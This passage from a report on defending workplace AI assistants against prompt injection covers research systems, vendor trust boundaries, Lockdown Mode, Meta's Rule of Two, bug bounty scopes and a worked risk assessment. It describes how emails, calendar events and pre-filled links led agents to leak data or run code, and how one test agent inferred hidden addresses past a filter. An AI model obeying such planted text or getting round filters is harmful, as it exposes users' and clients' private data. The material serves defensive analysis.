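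SEAgent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39 per cent to zero. Ji and colleagues measured its effect on ordinary work with a different benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent scored 68 to 75 per cent for correct tool calls and an unprotected agent scored 63 to 79 per cent. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. These results cannot be compared with FIDES's because Ji and colleagues did not report how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks SEAgent could complete under the same rules.

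The policy checks took three to six milliseconds on average. SEAgent also has a component that decides which earlier information to bring into a new request. With this component switched on, a short task used about 1,250 more model tokens and took one to four seconds longer.

SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so a missing rule leaves a gap. A rule can also require SEAgent to ask the user, who may choose "Always allow this pattern". This creates a permanent exception, which a user tired of prompts may grant without much thought.

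### Filtering requests and results

SEAgent decides whether a tool may run, but a permitted tool can still return more than the task needs. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) place a program between the agent and the service that can narrow a request and remove parts of the result. They call this out-of-band policy enforcement. For the consultant, such a program could limit a mail search to this week's messages from clients and mask sign-in codes, even though the mail service's scope covers the whole mailbox.

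The person responsible for the data writes a policy that sets the maximum access an agent can have. The agent's developer can add restrictions but cannot remove any. The program also refuses any call that the policy doesn't expressly permit.

Millstone and colleagues, who work at the software company Redpanda Data, tested a simplified version of their production system in 3,621 trials. They used four models and simulated versions of the business services Jira and ServiceNow. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through.

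| Outcome | No protection | Rules in the prompt | Prompt rules and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did permitted work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Rules in the prompt made the models much better at leaving protected values out of their answers, but the models had usually already read those values. A hostile email could still have led a model to send them elsewhere. Filtering kept the data out of the model's context from the start. When a second model reviewed the agent's answers, the failure rate was 58.6 per cent because the review came too late.

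The fall in completed requests partly reflects the choice of tasks. The policy was supposed to refuse ten of the 71 requests and hold two for approval, and all twelve counted as incomplete. On the five tasks that needed no filtering, the agents completed 90 per cent of requests, but five tasks are too few to show how often the system would interfere with normal work. Filtering required no extra model calls, but Millstone and colleagues did not establish how much delay it adds.

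Some information still got out. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the company's usual address format. Another agent searched the hidden address field for fragments of text and reported how many records matched. The filter had removed the addresses from the results, but the counts showed which fragments the addresses contained. Limiting such searches would help, but banning all searches of hidden fields would also break legitimate filters.

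### Someone has to write the policy

All these systems enforce their rules as written, including any mistakes. Millstone and colleagues say their system cannot repair a policy that permits too much. If the consultant's firm forgets that a project mailing list includes a former client, a rule that allows messages to the list will let the summary reach that client every week.

Choosing labels requires similar judgement. In the FIDES experiment, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This made for a clear test, but a firm cannot know beforehand which fields an attacker will use. Marking too few can let an attack through, while marking too many stops the assistant from being useful.

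Ji and colleagues had a model propose SEAgent's labels and had people correct them, which reduces the work but still leaves people with the difficult choices. Both tasks that SEAgent wrongly blocked had used Wikipedia, which it had marked as unreliable. Ji and colleagues say that marking Wikipedia as trusted would solve the problem. But that change would also let anyone who can edit a Wikipedia page try to influence a sensitive action. Ji and colleagues defend fixed labels in general because such labels make decisions predictable and easy to audit.

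Filtering results by field requires a description of what each tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers had such a description. A firm would have to write descriptions for the rest and update them whenever a connector changed.

The rules also have to define which instructions count as the user's. FIDES and CaMeL treat the initial request as trusted, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as a gap. An attacker can exploit this gap with a link that opens the assistant with a request already filled in, as in SearchLeak and Claudy Day. The software would label the attacker's words as trusted, and its checks would then help to carry them out. If the software could distinguish pre-filled text from typed text, it could label the pre-filled text untrusted or show it to the user before running it.

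### Allowed actions with the wrong content

A system can allow the right action but use the wrong value. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this against CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message, but an attacker's text in that message supplied a different ID. CaMeL followed its plan correctly, reading the message and then granting access, but it gave that access to the attacker.

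A stricter policy could have prevented this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that an email address the quarantined model extracts from untrusted text stays untrusted. The same applies to an ID, so a policy could refuse to open the door for any ID extracted this way. But the daughter's real ID would have come from the same message, so the policy would have refused that too. The owner would have to type or confirm the ID, and the confirmation prompt would be worth reading because it concerns one value that the owner can check.

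Free text is harder to protect. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. They suggest that a stricter policy could also require the text of a message to be trusted, but this would block every summary of outside email. Kolluri and colleagues claim that checking labels can replace human approval as a defence against prompt injection, but not as a way to catch a model's own mistakes.

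The software could therefore check the recipient, while the consultant reads the summary before it goes out. If the summary includes a change to a client's bank details, the consultant should call the client on a number already on file, because the original email may be false too.

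## How written trust boundaries set the accepted level of risk

A consultant can catch a false bank account by calling the client, but only if they know that checking is their job. AI vendors assign such jobs in security whitepapers, help pages and the rules of their bug bounties (programmes that pay outside researchers for reporting flaws). In these documents, vendors state which parts of a system they protect, who is responsible for the rest, and which failures they will treat as defects.

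### What OpenAI puts inside its boundary

In its App Security Whitepaper, OpenAI places the data that ChatGPT reads through ordinary apps inside its "Enterprise trust boundary". Inside this boundary, OpenAI encrypts the data, keeps each customer's data separate, follows the workspace's retention settings and, by default, doesn't train models on it. Custom MCP services are outside the boundary because other people run them and OpenAI doesn't control what they store or for how long.

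Anything ChatGPT sends to a custom service therefore counts as shared with an outside company, even if the customer has set its workspace to keep data in one region. The customer has to make sure the service meets its legal requirements. If the consultant's firm has promised to keep client data in Europe, one query to a market-research server elsewhere could break that promise, and the firm would be responsible.

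This boundary concerns who holds the data. When ChatGPT fetches a stranger's email from Outlook, the email falls inside the boundary with the clients' invoices, because OpenAI holds both. The boundary doesn't separate the consultant's instructions from the stranger's. OpenAI relies on training, monitoring, blocked links and approval prompts to reduce the risk that the model will follow the stranger's instructions, but these don't remove it. OpenAI does not claim that everything "inside the trust boundary" is safe for the model to read, though an administrator could easily take the phrase that way.

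Some exclusions are easy to miss. ChatGPT's controls on custom connectors don't govern Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when staff run it in a terminal or code editor. OpenAI's agreement for handling US health data doesn't yet cover apps, so a hospital has to rely on its agreement with the connected service. OpenAI also keeps its exportable logs of app requests for only 30 days. A firm that first suspects a theft two months after it happened can't use them to check what ChatGPT sent unless it saved copies.

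The whitepaper is also inconsistent about approvals. According to one passage, ChatGPT requires the user's confirmation before it writes to an outside service, but according to another, administrators can limit confirmation to important or sensitive actions, or allow broader use. An administrator who relied on the first passage could wrongly assume that their workspace requires confirmation for every write.

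### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers customers an optional stricter limit called Lockdown Mode. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode in February for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. In June, OpenAI extended it to personal accounts and to companies that manage their own Business subscriptions. OpenAI designed the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most users. It has therefore accepted the risk that its ordinary protections leave for everyone else.

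OpenAI's Lockdown Mode aims to stop the last step of a data theft, in which the assistant sends data out. Hostile text can still reach the model. The table shows what the mode changes, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web and may not show them in answers, but users can still upload and generate them |
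| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel | Users can't give it network access |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them but can use files the user uploads |
| Memory | No change |
| Sharing conversations, and OpenAI's use of them for training | No change |
| Codex's network access | No change |

The Codex exception matters most for firms with software developers, because a developer in Lockdown Mode may still run a coding agent with open network access.

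The mode's restrictions on apps depend on the account. On personal and self-managed Business accounts, it blocks live connections and write actions that conflict with its protections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported in June that these users could still use connectors with synced data. Now that OpenAI has ended syncing, they may have few connectors left. They can also turn the mode off for a single chat, and probably will when a task needs the live web. Before doing so, they should check what private data that chat can reach.

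When a workspace has an administrator, that person chooses which apps and actions remain available in Lockdown Mode. If they leave an email-sending action on, an attacker may be able to use it to get data out, however strictly the mode limits browsing.

### How OpenAI rates apps and actions

To help administrators choose, OpenAI rates apps and actions by the risk that data will leave through them.

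| Action | Rating | OpenAI's advice or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Read or write in an untrusted app | High | Enable only trusted apps |
| Write in a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | High | Avoid this unless the result is certain to be hidden from an attacker |
| Write in a trusted app when only trusted people see the result | Medium | Riskier than reading, because it changes something |
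| Read in a trusted app | Medium | A weaker route out for data, but still a source of it |
| Search an index that the administrator manages | Medium | Fewer requests leave OpenAI, but the results can still expose sensitive data |

The ratings depend more on who can see the result than on whether the action changes anything. Reading from an untrusted app is rated as riskier than writing a note that only colleagues can see. That seems right given Rehberger's test of Deep Research, in which a connector limited to searching and fetching received secrets from project tickets.

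If an administrator enables only medium-risk actions and judges their visibility correctly, no app gives an attacker an obvious way to receive data. But visibility is easy to misjudge. For example, a calendar may look internal when a client still has access from an old project. OpenAI also leaves each administrator to decide which apps to trust, and doesn't assign probabilities to "high" and "medium" risk.

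No action gets a low rating. OpenAI warns that Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee that data won't leak, because enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new attack techniques still pose some risk. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer.

### Elevated Risk labels

Alongside Lockdown Mode, which removes risky features, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for users who keep those features. The labels mark a short list of features in ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's browser, Atlas, whose network access creates risks that the industry's defences don't yet fully address. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the setting that gives the agent internet access, with an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate.

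OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that better security has reduced the risk enough for general use. It doesn't specify a test or success rate that a feature must meet, so a customer can't tell from a missing label how much risk OpenAI now considers acceptable.

The labels leave the decision to the user. When OpenAI launched Atlas in 2025, it advised people to let the agent use their logged-in accounts only for well-defined tasks on very trusted sites. Willison objected that leaving such decisions to users unfairly burdens almost anyone. The same objection applies to the labels, although they probably help an administrator who has time to compare features. The consultant can learn from the labels that internet access is risky, but would also need to know how often attacks succeed.

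### The Rule of Two and its critics

OpenAI's ratings cover only its own products. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, is a general rule that any developer can apply. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an unsupervised agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
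- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent must be supervised through human review or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than the external communication element of Willison's lethal trifecta because it also covers harm such as deleting a client's thread.

An agent can swap one property for another during a session if it can't switch back. For example, the consultant's assistant could fetch competitors' prices from the web, then lose its outside connection before opening the clients' invoices.

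Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison considered the rule the best practical advice available, but objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B could change things only where the changes didn't matter, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

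Ayzenberg's reply answers the logical objection, but the rule then depends on which systems count as sensitive. A company might see no harm in an agent that books meeting rooms for anyone who emails. If a stranger then booked every room for a month, the company would probably decide that its booking system was sensitive.

Another critic, a blogger who annotated Meta's post, asked whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's own stored notes. The blogger guessed that it didn't, but thought that including them would become crucial for agents that keep notes. A mail assistant with memory and no web access has properties A and B because it reads outside mail. If saving a memory counts as changing state, the assistant also has C and needs supervision. Counting memory is safer, because a planted memory can take effect in a later session when the assistant can send data out.

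Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or what Meta calls lower-consequence results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. The rule allows an agent to have both A and B, which is enough for an injected prompt to put a false bank account in the client summary. If the consultant's firm sent money to that account, it might consider the consequence serious.

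### Who is responsible for what

By the following summer, the industry's shared advice was less strict than Meta's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The paper describes the limit as one proposed mitigation that may suit higher-risk uses, and warns that restricting an agent can make it less useful.

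The Forum divides responsibility for security among five groups. Model developers work to make models resistant to prompt injection and memory poisoning. Deployers, who offer the agent to users, handle isolation, least privilege, monitoring and logs. The companies that supply tools and the outside sites that agents visit also have responsibilities, and users decide what access to grant. The Forum wants the advice for each group to match what that group controls. The consultant can't retrain the model, for example, but can refuse to connect the mailbox.

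These groups don't fit workplace assistants neatly. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, while an administrator at the consultant's firm controls the connectors and some of the logs. The Forum doesn't address who should bear the loss if data leaks even though each group has done its part. It warns that some approval prompts may create an "illusion of oversight" because people click through them, which fits the results of Anthropic's tester study.

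### Which failures count as defects

Bug bounty rules show more precisely which risks a vendor will tolerate. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injection that makes an agent leak private data or do something harmful, but only if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules.

The 50 per cent threshold means OpenAI's staff can reproduce the attacks that qualify. It also excludes an attack that works 10 per cent of the time, even though attackers can try many assistants and don't need anything more reliable. The restructuring email that worked on ChatGPT half the time would only just qualify.

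Microsoft names data theft as one of the most widely demonstrated effects of prompt injection. It pays between $100 and $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, but researchers must demonstrate an effect on customers' security. Google (2023) excludes issues it already knows about, and Anthropic gave the same reason for not paying Paul. This is a reasonable way to avoid paying twice for the same discovery. But when a vendor lists a broad type of attack as known, researchers have less reason to look for new versions of it, and users remain exposed until the vendor fixes the underlying problem.

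Some warnings are hard for users to follow. eSecurity Planet's *Claude’s File Feature Poses Security Risks* reports that Anthropic limited how long tasks could run in Claude's 2025 file feature, isolated enterprise customers' environments and offered lists of permitted sites. For the remaining risk, Anthropic recommended that users monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. The consultant would have to notice a theft in progress and stop Claude before the upload finished.

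A Hacker News discussion on Brian Lovin's site quotes Google's unusually frank warning about its coding tool, Antigravity. The agent is cautious with sensitive files, but "there's no enforcement", according to Google's page of known issues. A developer who reads this knows to keep passwords out of the agent's reach.

### Attacks that vendors call expected

A vendor can reject a vulnerability report because the attack uses access that its documents already allow. In February 2026, the security firm LayerX showed that a calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on a user's computer. The attack used Claude Desktop Extensions, MCP servers that people install on their own machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the user had only asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". LayerX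 rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10 and estimated that it affected 50 extensions and over 10,000 users.

Anthropic declined to fix it because it "falls outside our current threat model". The company argued that the user must have installed these tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts, and that people should be as careful with MCP servers as with any other software. Roy Paz of LayerX replied that AI products need deep access to be useful, but their vendors don't see themselves as responsible when that access leads to harm. Paz wants a clear division of responsibility for each layer.

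Anthropic is right that the user granted the access, but someone who installs a calendar reader and a tool for running code has not knowingly agreed to let anyone who can send a calendar invitation run code. The danger comes from combining the two tools, and Anthropic's answer would be fairer if the product warned users about it.

In another case, Anthropic reversed its position on scope. On 25 October 2025, Rehberger reported that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account, a route that Oasis Security's Claudy Day attack later used. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Rehberger considered it a security vulnerability because private data left the user's control. SecurityWeek reports that after Rehberger published the attack, Anthropic told him that such reports were in scope and attributed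 the rejection to a process mistake.

Google took a middle position on Antigravity's known issues, paying nothing for reports of them but working on fixes. The list of these issues included data theft and running an attacker's code, both through prompt injection. According to Willison, Google marked one researcher's report as intended behaviour in November 2025. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* says that Google started publishing the list after researchers began reporting the problems. Rehberger had reported some of them in May 2025 to Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed for the product. Anyone who installed Antigravity before the list appeared could not have used the list to decide whether to accept the risk.

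Microsoft's decisions on Copilot are easier to reconcile. It rejected four reports from the engineer John Russell because they didn't meet its criteria for a vulnerability, according to TecnetOne. One involved prompt injection that revealed Copilot's system prompt, its standing instructions. But Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, the Cloud Security Alliance notes. SearchLeak took a victim's email, whereas a system prompt normally contains no customer data. Even so, Microsoft has described cases like EchoLeak, which it fixed, as unexpected misuse of tools that hadn't "failed" in a conventional sense.

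### When the software does not match the document

A clear boundary is of little use if the software doesn't enforce it. Microsoft 365 lets administrators set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing emails and files with chosen sensitivity labels. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails despite such policies. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a coding error let Copilot use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected.

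Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix a week later. According to TechInformed, the fix had reached most affected customers by 20 February, but Microsoft had not disclosed when the fault began, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot had processed.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's defence that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Microsoft also told the BBC, in a statement GMX also carried, that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", although Copilot should have excluded the protected content. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* counters that the policy was meant to limit what the AI could process, and that Copilot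 had no permission to process these emails.

Both statements can be true, because two boundaries were involved. The boundary between users held, so a colleague couldn't use Copilot to read the consultant's drafts, but the boundary between the consultant's confidential mail and the assistant failed. A user who received a summary of their own email probably suffered little harm. But if a session also contained a hostile message, an attacker could have tried to steal emails that the administrator believed Copilot would never open. Sent mail often quotes what a client wrote, so clients' words were at risk too.

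Administrators can test for such faults. The writer at Office 365 IT Pros sent a confidential message about an invented project and asked Copilot about it. Microsoft had fixed the fault by then, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents. A firm could repeat this test every month in each mail folder. The test would show whether the policy works for ordinary questions, but not whether it withstands an attack.

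Google's Antigravity had a similar mismatch. Its Secure Mode was supposed to restrict the agent, but CyberScoop reports that researchers at Pillar Security could still get the agent to run an attacker's code with the mode on. Google patched the flaw about seven weeks after the researchers reported it and paid a bounty.

### A worked assessment

Suppose the consultant's firm wants an assistant that summarises client mail, remembers past conversations and looks up companies on the live web. The assistant's mail token is read-only, and it has no tool for sending mail or changing anything in a connected service. For each part of the system, the firm can list what private data it holds, who could plant text in it and where data could go from it.

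| Part | Private data | Who can plant text | Where data can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail connector | The whole mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | The mail provider, which already has the mail |
| Memory | Facts from earlier sessions | Anyone whose text the assistant read in those sessions, or whose pre-filled link the consultant opened | Later sessions |
| Web search and browsing | None | Anyone who runs a website | Search companies and any site the assistant opens |
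| Answer on screen | Anything the assistant includes | Anyone who can influence the model through the other parts | Outside servers, if the product loads images from them |

Although the assistant is read-only, it has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so under that rule it shouldn't run unsupervised in this form.

The firm can make a rough estimate of the likelihood of an attack. If each hostile email has a probability p of success and n of them reach the assistant in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

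1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A success rate that looks low for one email may be too high over a year. With 20 hostile emails a year and the public competition's success rates of 0.5 to 8.5 per cent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be between 10 and 83 per cent. The true chance could be well below this range, because 20 is a guess, the competition's rules favoured the attackers, and the formula treats each attempt as independent, though one attacker may send the same failed text many times.

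Removing the live web helps more than choosing a slightly better model. If the assistant can read only stored pages and the product blocks outside images, a theft through those routes fails whatever p is. The firm could do this in ChatGPT by giving the consultant a Lockdown Mode role and enabling only the mail connector's read actions, which OpenAI would rate as medium risk. The administrator would have to turn off memory separately. The consultant would lose current web pages and any remembered preferences.

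The firm could also limit who can plant text. OpenAI lets enterprise administrators restrict the values that a model passes to a tool, and gives the example of an email search that covers only approved senders. If the firm approved only its clients, a stranger's email would no longer reach the assistant through the search. A client could still forward a hostile message, and the summary would leave out a new client's first email until somebody added the client's address.

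After these changes, some risks remain, and the firm should record who accepts each one.

| Remaining risk | What the firm can do about it | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| A client's message contains text that distorts the summary | Check important figures in the original email and confirm new bank details by phone | The consultant, for each summary |
| An attacker finds a new way to get data out | Keep copies of the logs and be ready to disconnect the mailbox | The partner responsible for client data |
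| The vendor's software fails to apply a setting | Test the settings regularly with invented confidential messages | The same partner |

The partner is better placed to accept the second and third risks than the administrator who configures the assistant, because the partner can weigh the time saved against the loss of a client. The vendor, OpenAI, has not accepted them. It warns that Lockdown Mode offers no guarantee, so the firm bears the risk as soon as it connects the mailbox, even if nobody there has decided to accept it.

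Clients would suffer much of the harm from a leak, but none of these documents requires their consent. The firm could ask for it anyway and leave anyone who refuses off the list of approved senders. That wouldn't fully protect those who refuse, since other people's emails may quote theirs.

The partner's decision applies only to the setup the firm assessed. If the mail connector gains a tool or the consultant asks for live web access, the firm needs to fill in the first table again. For occasional company research, a separate session with no access to mail or memory would be simpler.
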